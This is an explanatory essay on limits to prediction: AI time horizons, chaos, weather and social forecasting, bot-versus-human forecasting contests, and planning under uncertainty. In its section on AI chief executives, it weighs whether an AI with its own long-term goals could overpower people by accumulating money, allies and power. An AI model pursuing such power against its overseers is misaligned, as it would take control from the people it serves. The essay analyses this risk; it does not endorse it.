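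*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an extreme example. It tries to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when the model must answer without first writing out its reasoning. The available tests were too easy, and the fitted curve gave a horizon of 150 minutes. Adding ten imaginary tests, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and counting them all as failures cut the estimate to about 19 minutes, although the model's actual answers were the same.

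The human times are uncertain as well. Few people attempt each long task, some tasks have no successful human attempt, and METR sometimes relies on an expert's guess. A task may seem very long only because the people who tried it were slow, and a system that completes it will then appear more capable than it is. For the older tasks, METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for such noise might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

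The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person's time and another's would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time could also be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, because those tasks would look shorter than they should.

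Doublings of the time horizon may not all reflect the same gain in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in horizons may have needed less improvement than it seemed to.

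The kind of task matters even more. METR (2026) found that horizons were similar for software and mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models' vision was poor. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the difference to real work being much messier than a benchmark.

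METR's latest tests also included work that requires judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so their results can't be the ceiling for that task. Training is a more likely cause of the weak results, since reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer.

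The growth in time horizons is strong evidence against a ceiling near human ability on well-specified software tasks, but it can't rule out a higher one. METR doesn't estimate a ceiling by fitting a curve that levels off, because there is no sign of slowing and small changes in the data would change the estimate enormously.

METR also chooses self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success, so environmental entropy has little effect on the results. An engineer who has all the files and a precise description of a bug can usually find it with enough skill and effort. But an investor choosing between two new companies may read everything available about both and still not know which will survive.

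## How far ahead the world can be predicted

In a chaotic system, small errors about the starting state grow exponentially, so even a forecaster who knows exactly how the system works can't predict it for long. An initial error e becomes, after time t,

e·exp(λt),

where λ is the growth rate, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent. The predictability horizon is the time ahead beyond which the best forecast is no better than long-run averages. If the forecast reaches that point when the error has grown to size Δ, the horizon is

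T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/e).

The logarithm is why better measurement of a chaotic system brings diminishing returns.

Pinball shows how short the prediction horizon can be. Suppose a ball heading straight at a round disk hits it a distance e to one side of where we expected. The surface is tilted slightly differently there, so the ball leaves at a different angle. By the time it has travelled a distance d to the next disk, the error has grown to e(1 + 2d/R), where R is the radius of the disk. If d is twice R, the error is five times as large. AI Impacts uses a factor of about five in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. At that rate, 12 bounces multiply the error by 5¹², or about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom grows to about 2.4 centimetres, roughly the size of a disk.

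A camera that located a pinball to within a tenth of a millimetre would let someone predict about 3.4 bounces. Measuring a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, would add only 8.6 more, for a total of 12. A further thousandfold improvement would add about four more, because the error grows about fivefold with each bounce and 5⁴ is 625, but AI Impacts argues that nobody can measure a pinball's position more finely than the width of an atom. The 12-bounce limit depends on that premise, and it applies to predicting the ball's path, not the player's score.

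Averages can stay predictable after the details have become unpredictable. Someone who has watched thousands of balls may know what share leave on the left, even though they can't say where the next one will go. But Heninger and Johnson point out that in some chaotic systems the averages also drift unpredictably, and that others can settle into quite different patterns depending on how they start.

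### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Meteorologists have long held that a particular day's weather can be forecast at most about two weeks ahead. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this figure to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks.

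Three years later, Edward Lorenz argued that better measurement might never extend forecasts much further. Errors about small features, such as a single thundercloud, grow faster than errors about large ones, such as a storm system, and then spread to them. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half as wide takes about 63% as long to turn over. Suppose an error takes one day to spread from features 100 km wide to features 200 km wide. It then takes 0.63 days to spread from 50 km to 100 km, 0.40 days from 25 km to 50 km, and so on. Observing ever smaller features adds 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … days to the forecast, and this sum never exceeds about 1.7 days. So if Lorenz's argument applies to the real atmosphere, there is a ceiling on how far ahead forecasts can reach, as well as diminishing returns from better measurement.

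More recent estimates are somewhat longer. According to the studies that Vonich and Hakim review, cutting the errors in today's starting conditions tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. Simulations detailed enough to represent thunderstorms gave about 17 days there and more than 20 in the tropics. Averaging many forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, which cancels some of the errors, extended useful forecasts to about 23 days.

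### Thirty-day forecasts made in hindsight

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They ran a forecast from the best available estimate of the atmosphere, compared it with the weather that followed, and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this hundreds of times for each of 732 starting times in 2020. The error ten days ahead fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they adjusted the starting conditions to fit 32 days of weather, using more precise arithmetic. These forecasts remained useful by a common standard for 27.5 days and kept some measurable skill for 33 days.

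Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because choosing the starting conditions required knowing the next few weeks' weather. Vonich and Hakim argue that the forecasts are still evidence about how far ahead weather can be predicted. If small errors always grew fast enough to ruin a forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions should have worked for a month. The adjustments were also about as large as the usual errors in estimating the state of the atmosphere, so the adjusted starting conditions were not wildly implausible.

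But the adjustments could also have made up for faults in GraphCast. To check this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced its four-day forecast error by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. Pangu-Weather couldn't use all the adjusted information, which may explain part of the difference, but much of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast.

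Vonich and Hakim's follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), considerably weakens the case for a longer limit. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again in hindsight, for 36 starting dates in 2017. Fitting about 90,000 numbers, equal to 0.25% of the model's parameters, cut the ten-day error by 86%. Fitting only 1,536 numbers cut it by 71%. Changing the model can't make the measurements of the atmosphere's starting state more accurate, so a large improvement in hindsight doesn't show that poor measurement caused the error.

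Vonich and Hakim then allowed a change to the starting conditions only if it improved the forecasts of both models. Over the first ten days, the gain in GraphCast from new starting conditions alone fell from 79% to 31%, while the gain in Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. The new gains are probably closer to what better measurement could achieve, although they too rely on hindsight, and the two models may share some faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on predicting the atmosphere, because they can't tell meaningful corrections from overfitting.

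Another reason to doubt that GraphCast can reveal the atmosphere's limit is that tiny errors seem to grow too slowly in machine-learning weather models. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026), Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues added tiny errors to several models. The smallest errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based models, but grew slowly in machine-learning models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute the slow growth to training data that leave out small, fast features of the weather. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather* (2026) also reports that four recent AI models poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors.

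Leaving out those features seems to make the forecasts better. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the 24-hour version gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, but the 1-hour version did so for only 2.0 days, and small errors grew much faster in it. Some of this drop may be due to errors accumulating over 24 times as many steps. But they found the same pattern in a simple artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A model trained on all the variables at the finest time step predicted the slow ones about seven times worse than a model trained on only the slow ones at longer intervals.

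A model can therefore learn the average effect of small features without tracking them. This helps forecasters, but it may make the model more predictable than the atmosphere it imitates. Vonich and Hakim suggested in their first paper that small errors may hardly affect large weather systems in the real atmosphere either, in which case the models are right to ignore them. The experiments so far don't settle this. They make the two-week limit less certain, but they don't show that the true limit is a month.

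Even if weather can be predicted a month ahead, a working forecast would need a way to find the better starting conditions from observations available on the day, which Vonich and Hakim don't have. When they added the average of their 732 adjustments to the ordinary starting conditions, the error over 30 days fell by only 1–2%, because most of each adjustment was specific to its date. *HealDA* (2026) describes a model trained to estimate the state of the atmosphere directly from observations, but the model's estimates were still worse than those of ERA5, the standard record of past weather.

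How far ahead one can predict also depends on what one is predicting. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) argue that weather models do badly beyond two weeks partly because their training makes them predict fine details that are no longer predictable. They trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It did about as well as the leading physics-based system from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. A farmer may be able to learn that next month will probably be dry, but not whether it will rain on a given day.

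### How predictable are people's lives?

No known equations describe how families or fashions change, so researchers estimate the limits on social prediction by testing how accurately anyone can predict. The largest such test was the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child. Teams of researchers received nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each family, collected up to the child's ninth birthday, and predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted. Teams could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers withheld others to test the predictions.

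The 160 teams did badly. A common measure of accuracy, R², is 0 for someone who predicts the average for every family and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is only 11% smaller than if one guessed the average for every family. The best entries were only slightly better than a simple formula that used four pieces of information about each family.

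These results show only that 160 teams couldn't predict much from this dataset, not that most of what happens to a child is chance. About 2,000 families is a small number to learn from, and a survey can miss a great deal. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the predictions had failed. They distinguished things that nobody could have measured in time, such as an event after the last survey, from things that the survey didn't ask about or measured poorly. The first kind limits anyone forecasting from that date, but better questions could reduce the second. Larger datasets would also help researchers learn which facts matter, though the interviews can't show how high R² would go with these improvements.

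The best way to separate chance from missing data is to run the same situation more than once. Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this in 2006 with a music website, where more than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they could see how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and started with no downloads.

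Different songs became hits in different worlds. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts came first in one world and 40th in another. The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but there was a lot of variation in between. More information about the songs couldn't have helped a forecaster predict these differences, because the songs were the same in every world. The forecaster would have had to know which visitors would arrive first in each world and what they would choose. The differences were larger when the website listed the songs in order of popularity, so the site's design affected how unpredictable the results were.

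Studies of real social networks can't repeat history in this way. Travis Martin, Watts and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how widely links would spread on Twitter, using data about the content, the person who posted it and how that person's earlier posts had done. Their best models explained less than half of the variation. They then simulated a similar network in which they knew everything about how posts spread. Predictions could be much better in the simulation, but only when all the posts were about equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Small departures from these conditions made the predictions much worse. Martin and colleagues concluded that real forecasts were probably not far below the limit, though this conclusion depends on how well the simulation represents the real network.

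A short wait can make prediction easier. Justin Cheng and colleagues (2014) tried to predict whether a photo that had been reshared five times on Facebook would reach ten reshares. About half did, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time, while their model was right almost 80% of the time. Much of its information came from how quickly the first few reshares had happened, which doesn't exist before anyone has reshared the photo.

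Some behaviour is much more regular. In 2010 Chaoming Song, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people. The records showed the nearest phone mast each time someone used their phone. The team estimated the entropy of each person's next location from how often the same sequences of places recurred. It was typically about 0.8 bits, compared with about 6 bits if each person had chosen at random among the places they visited. Using Fano's inequality, the team calculated that the best possible method would predict a person's next location correctly about 93% of the time.

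That figure is high mainly because people tend to stay where they are. Someone who predicts that a sleeping person will be in the same place an hour later is nearly always right. Edin Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard (2017) used location data from 604 people in Copenhagen to estimate the limit for predicting where people go next when they do move, and found a lower figure of 71%. Both limits apply to a forecaster who knows only where the person has been. One who could also read the person's calendar might do much better.

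### Scoring forecasts of world events

Forecasting contests ask about events such as elections, company results and wars, and score the answers once the outcome is known. The Brier score is a common measure. If a forecaster gives an event a probability q, the score is (q − 1)² if it happens and q² if it doesn't, so lower is better. Let p be the best probability anyone could give with the available information. The average score is then

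(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part measures the forecaster's error, and skill can reduce it to zero. The second is unavoidable uncertainty. If p is 70%, a perfect forecaster averages 0.21, while someone who says either 50% or 90% averages 0.25.

Nobody knows p for a real event, so a score on a single question can't be divided this way. Good calibration over many questions doesn't reveal p either, because a calibrated forecaster may be ignoring useful information. The best average score achieved puts an upper limit on the unavoidable part, just as a language model's loss does on the entropy of text. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, then the best AI model listed. A perfect forecaster would average about 0.081 on events that each had a 91% chance of going the expected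 way.

These scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. As Scott Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a perfect record is unimpressive if the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Contests therefore compare forecasters on the same questions. The forecasting website Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. It hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them.

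On most questions, the head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for what actually happened divided by the professionals'. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the averages so far:

| Period | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
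|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals beat the bots by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a statistical tie. The p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could be about 6 points in either direction. The professionals still looked a little stronger individually. Four of them beat every bot, and they took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

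AI has done better still in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot was leading the summer contest and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second in September, the first win for an AI in the cup, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Luck affects who wins a contest more than it affects a team's average, because the winner of a large field is usually both skilled and lucky.

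In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion from its separate ForecastBench test, announcing that the best AI models were probably level with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores come from a single exercise in July 2024, when the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. This is a fair criticism of ForecastBench, but it doesn't apply to Metaculus, whose professionals compete on the same new questions as the bots.

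### A shared ceiling or two curves crossing?

The Croatian newspaper Jutarnji list, in its version of an article from *The Economist*, says the key question is whether prediction has limits that neither people nor AI can pass. One would expect a tie between people and AI if both had reached such a limit, but also if AI were improving quickly and happened to be passing people in 2026.

Two teams could tie because both are nearly perfect or because both are equally bad. The head-to-head score alone can't distinguish these explanations, because unavoidable uncertainty affects both teams equally and cancels out. The average score measures only which team's probabilities are closer to the best possible ones.

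Two perfect forecasters with the same information would give the same probabilities on every question, so a score comparing them would always be zero. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Its confidence interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, implies that scores on individual questions typically varied by about 18 points. One team would then typically have given the actual outcome a probability about a fifth higher than the other team did. So unless the teams had different information, at least one was below the ceiling.

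It needn't have been far below the ceiling, though. If Metaculus averaged the two teams' probabilities on each question, disagreements of this size would make the combined forecast score about 0.4 points better than the average of the two teams' scores. The ceiling must be at least that far above the teams' average. But 0.4 points is tiny compared with the 20 points that separated the teams in 2025, and the teams may share errors that averaging can't reveal. The disagreement is therefore consistent with a ceiling half a point above their average or one much higher.

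The trend is also inconclusive. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the bots gained about 2 points a month on the professionals. At that rate they would have been about 7 points ahead by the summer, but they were still level. They may have been approaching a ceiling, but the shortfall is only about one and a half standard errors, allowing for the uncertainty in all three results, so it could easily be chance. The questions also change from season to season.

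Market prices are another possible guide to the ceiling, since they combine what many people know. *The copier line* examines 527 forecasters on ForecastBench who were shown a market price for each question. Of these, 442 scored worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it. This suggests that little further skill may be possible on those questions. However, a forecaster would need a long record to prove a small advantage over the market, and even if nobody has yet beaten the price, its accuracy could still be well below the ceiling.

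A few more seasons of the Metaculus comparison would help show whether the bots and the professionals face a shared ceiling. If the bots pull clearly ahead on the same questions, the professionals can't have been at that ceiling, unless the bots won by finding information the professionals lacked. If new generations of bots stay level with the professionals for years, a ceiling becomes more likely, especially if bots with quite different designs start to give the same probabilities.

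A more direct test would give AI systems of varying capability the same documents and vary how long they reason. If their scores stopped improving at the same point, and only new information, such as an unpublished poll, raised them again, that would be good evidence of a ceiling. Researchers could repeat the test for forecasts made a day, a month and a year before each event, since the ceiling probably falls as the event gets further away. They would also need to vary the kind of question. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions, but that nobody knows how well this ability extends to other kinds, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

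## Acting well in a world that cannot be predicted

Forecasting contests reward people for predicting events, but most useful work is making things happen. A limit on prediction limits achievement only if an agent who can't predict a system also can't plan well in it. Jeffrey Heninger assumes this in his AI Impacts essay on pinball, and concludes that a chaotic system puts a ceiling on any player's skill, however intelligent the player.

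Heninger analyses a physicist's version of pinball, in which the player launches a ball once on a flat, frictionless board and tries to keep it bouncing between three disks for as long as possible. The premise is true of this game. The player can do nothing after the launch, so nobody can plan more than about 12 bounces, and any further ones are luck.

In real pinball, the player can act repeatedly. Heninger notes that professionals catch the ball with the flippers, then aim it at a ramp that scores a lot of points and returns the ball to the flippers. They avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. Heninger thinks this shows how little skill can achieve in those parts. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that this way of playing refutes Heninger's conclusion. Experts can keep a ball in play until they are too tired to go on, and the bounce calculation does not measure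 how many points they can score. They would play the same way if the limit on prediction were 120 bounces instead of 12.

Branwen is right about real pinball. Heninger's calculation gives a ceiling only for tasks where every player must go through the chaotic part, as in the physicist's game. So for any real task, one has to ask whether the unpredictable part can be avoided and what avoiding it would require. Sometimes it can't be avoided, and Heninger suspects that pinball designers make some ramps release extra balls to bring the chaos back.

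### Correcting errors before they grow

Anyone who balances a stick on their palm is controlling an unstable system. Left uncorrected, a small lean in a one-metre stick grows about 46-fold every second, so a lean of one millimetre becomes nearly five centimetres, and the stick soon falls. But someone who corrects the lean ten times a second lets it grow by only 47% between corrections. They can keep the stick up for as long as they like, even though they can't predict where it would be three seconds after they stopped.

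Control theory gives the minimum information this takes. If errors in a simple linear system grow by a factor g every second, a controller needs at least log₂ g bits of information about the system each second to keep the errors bounded. For the stick, the minimum is about 5.5 bits a second. In Heninger's game, errors grow fivefold with each bounce, so a player who could nudge the ball after every bounce would need only about 2.3 bits per bounce to keep it between the disks. The 12-bounce limit would disappear because the player would no longer have to put all the information into the launch.

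Speed can therefore replace foresight. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is unstable and would escape within milliseconds, but magnets that respond even faster can hold it in place, and the systems that control them don't have to be very intelligent. Some unstable systems can be kept stable without any measurements. A pendulum will stand upside down if its pivot shakes up and down fast enough, because the shaking, on average, pushes the pendulum back towards the vertical whenever it leans. If the pendulum is 20 centimetres long and its pivot moves one centimetre each way, the pivot has to shake at least about 32 times a second.

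Fast feedback requires energy and equipment, and feedback fails when the results arrive too late. Someone who saw the stick after a one-second delay would be correcting a lean that had since grown 46-fold. Feedback on many important decisions takes much longer. A school reform may take 15 years to show its effect on earnings, and a drug may cause cancer 20 years after a patient takes it. An agent that thinks a thousand times faster than a person still has to wait for those results.

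### Small pushes in sensitive places

The sensitivity that makes a chaotic system hard to predict also makes it easy to move. If errors grow fivefold with each bounce, so do the effects of deliberate nudges. Nudging the ball by a thousandth of a millimetre changes its position by about three millimetres five bounces later. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used this kind of sensitivity to send the ISEE-3 spacecraft to a comet with the fuel left over from its first mission. Small, well-timed burns, followed by several passes of the Moon, greatly changed its path.

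A push is useful only if it is larger than the errors already present. If the player knows the ball's position only to within a tenth of a millimetre, that error grows to about 31 centimetres over the same five bounces, far larger than the effect of the push. The NASA engineers could measure the spacecraft's position very accurately and had weeks between burns to correct mistakes. Nobody can do this for a hurricane. If the flap of a butterfly's wings can start a hurricane, another flap could presumably prevent it, but finding that flap would require measurements that forecasters don't have. Steering a chaotic system with small pushes therefore requires good short-range prediction, although it can make long-range prediction unnecessary.

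### Making the unknown matter less

An agent can also choose plans that work whatever happens. In Branwen's example, an agent has two options. One leads to a world that nobody can predict even one step ahead, and the other always gives the highest possible reward. The agent only has to learn to choose the second option, and being unable to predict the first doesn't reduce its reward. Real choices are rarely this easy, because the predictable option often gives a smaller reward. A company that sells only products with steady demand avoids most failures but gives up the chance of a great success.

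Buffers and insurance limit the damage when surprises happen. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1% chance of burning down this year. It can't tell which houses will burn, but it can expect about 100 fires, and if the fires are independent, there will be more than 130 less than once every 500 years on average. So it can keep enough money for 130 fires and pay almost every claim, though the money for the extra 30 sits idle in most years. The method fails when the losses aren't independent, for example if one wildfire burns 2,000 of the houses.

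A more powerful agent may be able to change the environment itself. A pinball player could add flippers or drag the ball with a magnet. A government that can't predict hurricanes can stop subsidising insurance for houses on the coast, so that fewer people live where hurricanes strike. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped that people would eventually control the weather where they couldn't predict it. These changes take money, permission and time, and may have unpredictable effects. They also depend more on the agent's power than on its intelligence, though an intelligent agent may be better at acquiring power.

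### When short-range forecasts are enough

Economists have worked out how much the distant future matters to someone who can keep adjusting. In the model that Millner and Heyen (2018) present in *Prediction*, the best choice changes unpredictably from one period to the next. In each period the decision-maker sets X, while the ideal value turns out to be θ, and pays

½(X − θ)² + ½α(change in X)².

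The first term is the penalty for being badly adapted to present conditions. The second is the penalty for adjusting, and α sets its size. Because this term squares the change, moving ten units at once incurs ten times the total penalty of moving one unit in each of ten periods, which makes early warnings valuable. In every period, the decision-maker receives a new forecast for each future period.

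The best policy is a weighted average of the present value of X and the expected ideal values for the current period and every later one. Suppose α is 3, which Millner and Heyen consider fairly large, and the decision-maker counts a loss in the next period as 95% as important as one now. Their formula gives a weight of 58% to the present value of X, 19% to the ideal for the current period and 11% to the ideal for the next. The ideal for the period ten periods ahead gets only about 0.05%.

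Millner and Heyen then ask how the decision-maker would divide a fixed total amount of accuracy among forecasts at different ranges. The decision-maker would put most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into forecasts more than ten periods ahead, even when adjusting is extremely expensive. This is because distant events eventually become near ones, and accurate short-range forecasts can then correct the errors of earlier long-range ones. If one ignores this updating and values each forecast separately, long-range forecasts can look more valuable than short-range ones because the distant future is more uncertain.

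Being unable to predict far ahead need not limit long-term success. A firm that can forecast only the next few quarters may do nearly as well over ten years as one that can forecast all ten, provided it can adjust as it goes.

The provision matters because some decisions come only once. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, gives the example of a farmer who has planted a crop and can't swap it two months later when the rain fails. Such a farmer needs a good forecast for the whole season. Millner and Heyen's model also leaves out irreversible disasters. A bad choice in one period does some harm but never prevents the decision-maker from continuing. The decision-maker in the model also can't affect the environment. Millner and Heyen think the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than the world's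 efforts to prevent it.

### Opponents who want to be unpredictable

An intelligent opponent can deliberately block ways of coping with unpredictability. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses at random with equal probabilities can't lose on average, even to a superintelligence, and needs no insight into the opponent. An opponent can exploit someone who always relies on the same safe plan, and a company with small cash reserves gives a richer rival a reason to start a price war.

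But this ceiling also depends on what a player can observe and do. Engineers at the Ishikawa laboratory in Japan built a robot hand that wins rock-paper-scissors every time without predicting the person's choice. A high-speed camera sees which shape the person's hand is starting to form, and the robot plays the winning shape before the person can notice the delay. A stronger player may also be able to refuse the game, bribe the referee or change the rules, so randomness protects the weaker side only while the stronger side has no such way around it.

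### Would an AI make a better chief executive?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), make the best case that intelligence has diminishing returns in long-range planning. Forecasting as well as possible takes more skill the further ahead one looks, up to the predictability horizon. Past that point a simple rule does as well as anything, so little skill is needed. Intelligence is therefore most useful at middle distances. Barak and Edelman cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who similarly advises forecasters to work on questions too hard for a rule of thumb but not so hard that effort is useless.

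They therefore predict that an AI engineer will be far more useful than an AI chief executive. An engineer produces something that other people can judge on its merits, such as a program or a bridge design. A bridge has to last for decades, but engineers can test its stability before they build it. A chief executive chooses a strategy for the next ten years, and nobody can be sure it is good until the company has tried it.

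A chess program may sacrifice its queen based on an enormous tree of moves and replies. Barak and Edelman doubt that similar plans would work in business, because too much of each branch depends on chance. If a plan needs ten independent events to go as forecast, and each forecast is 80% reliable, the plan succeeds 11% of the time. They also doubt that a company's board would blindly trust an AI whose strategy it couldn't understand.

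Barak and Edelman then imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage. They use this to argue that an AI with long-term goals of its own would not easily overpower people who had other AI systems to help them.

The argument is convincing for plans that depend on a long chain of forecasts, but an agent can gain a long-run advantage without such a plan. Money, allies and technical knowledge are useful in most futures, so an agent that is better at acquiring them gains a lead without knowing what it will use them for. The distant future is also partly predictable, since world output and technology have grown for centuries instead of fluctuating around an average. Barak and Edelman could reply that a simple rule such as "invest in research" takes advantage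 of this growth, and that people can follow it too. That is true, but following the rule well takes thousands of smaller decisions about whom to hire and what to build, and these are the medium-term decisions at which Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel.

Millner and Heyen's result supports the same conclusion. If frequent adjustment can replace long-range forecasts, a chief executive's ten-year task is largely a series of shorter ones. The all-AI firm could then be better at every step, but the firm with the human chief executive could be just as good if that person followed the AI advisers each time. It would fall behind if decisions came faster than the person could review them, or if the person often overruled good advice. So which firm does better depends less on how predictable the world is than on how much a human in charge slows a firm down or prevents its mistakes.

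One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI needs only one long-range strategy that people can't match, so showing that most such strategies fail isn't enough. Another objected that scientists and engineers also make long-term plans. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. If AI becomes good at research that takes years to produce results, it will be hard to separate the engineer's work from the chief executive's.

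### Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman support their argument with the scores of Swedish men on tests that the army gave them at about age 18. If processing information were the key to leadership, they say, chief executives should come from the top 0.1% of the population. The averages are far lower:

| Occupation | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
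| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Chief executives of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower on cognitive ability. Their scores do rise with the size of the company, as expected if intelligence helped them do the job or get it. In *Are CEOs Born Leaders?*, Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018) also found that Swedish chief executives' pay rose almost linearly with their cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height. The relationship was fairly weak, though, and chief executives differed most from other skilled professionals in non-cognitive ability. In an earlier version, Adams and colleagues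 (2014) attributed less than a quarter of chief executives' extra pay to the three traits.

Intelligence may help chief executives at every level even though the Swedish average is 0.85, because other things, such as experience, charm and family connections, may matter more to who gets the job. Suppose companies choose the best one man in a thousand by some overall measure of suitability. If suitability depended only on intelligence, those chosen would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. If intelligence had a correlation of only 0.25 with suitability, they would average about 0.85.

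The test's top score is also only two standard deviations above average by Barak and Edelman's conversion, so the test can't show whether exceptionally intelligent men do better than very intelligent ones. Some of these men also don't apply for the job. According to Science Norway, Knüpfer and colleagues suggest that many of the most intelligent people may not want a job with so much pressure and uncertainty. Doctors may score high partly because medical schools select students by their grades.

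Above all, the data cover only the differences between people. With a correlation of 0.25, a man with average luck, charm and experience would need to be about 13 standard deviations above average in intelligence to match the typical executive's suitability. No such person exists, so the data can't show what would happen if one did. An AI could also differ from people in ways other than intelligence, for example by reading every message a company's employees send.

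Replying to critics on LessWrong, Edelman (posting as benedelman) agreed that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". He said good evidence about how intelligence affects long-term planning was very hard to find, which was a major source of his uncertainty about the whole argument. He added that even if more intelligent chief executives did perform better, good AI advisers might provide the same benefit.

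### AI systems that run businesses

Simulated businesses allow a more direct test, since researchers can put different AI systems in charge of the same company. In 2025 Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published *Vending-Bench*, in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending machine for many months. It starts with $500, pays a daily fee, orders stock and sets prices. The best model then available, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200 over five runs, while a person who tried the task once finished with $844. But the model's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

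The worst failures came from the models' own mistakes, not from customers' unpredictable behaviour. Some models assumed that a delivery had arrived when it hadn't, forgot their orders, or got stuck on something irrelevant and stopped selling. A more reliable agent could avoid these mistakes without better forecasts, so they are evidence of room for improvement rather than of a limit set by unpredictability.

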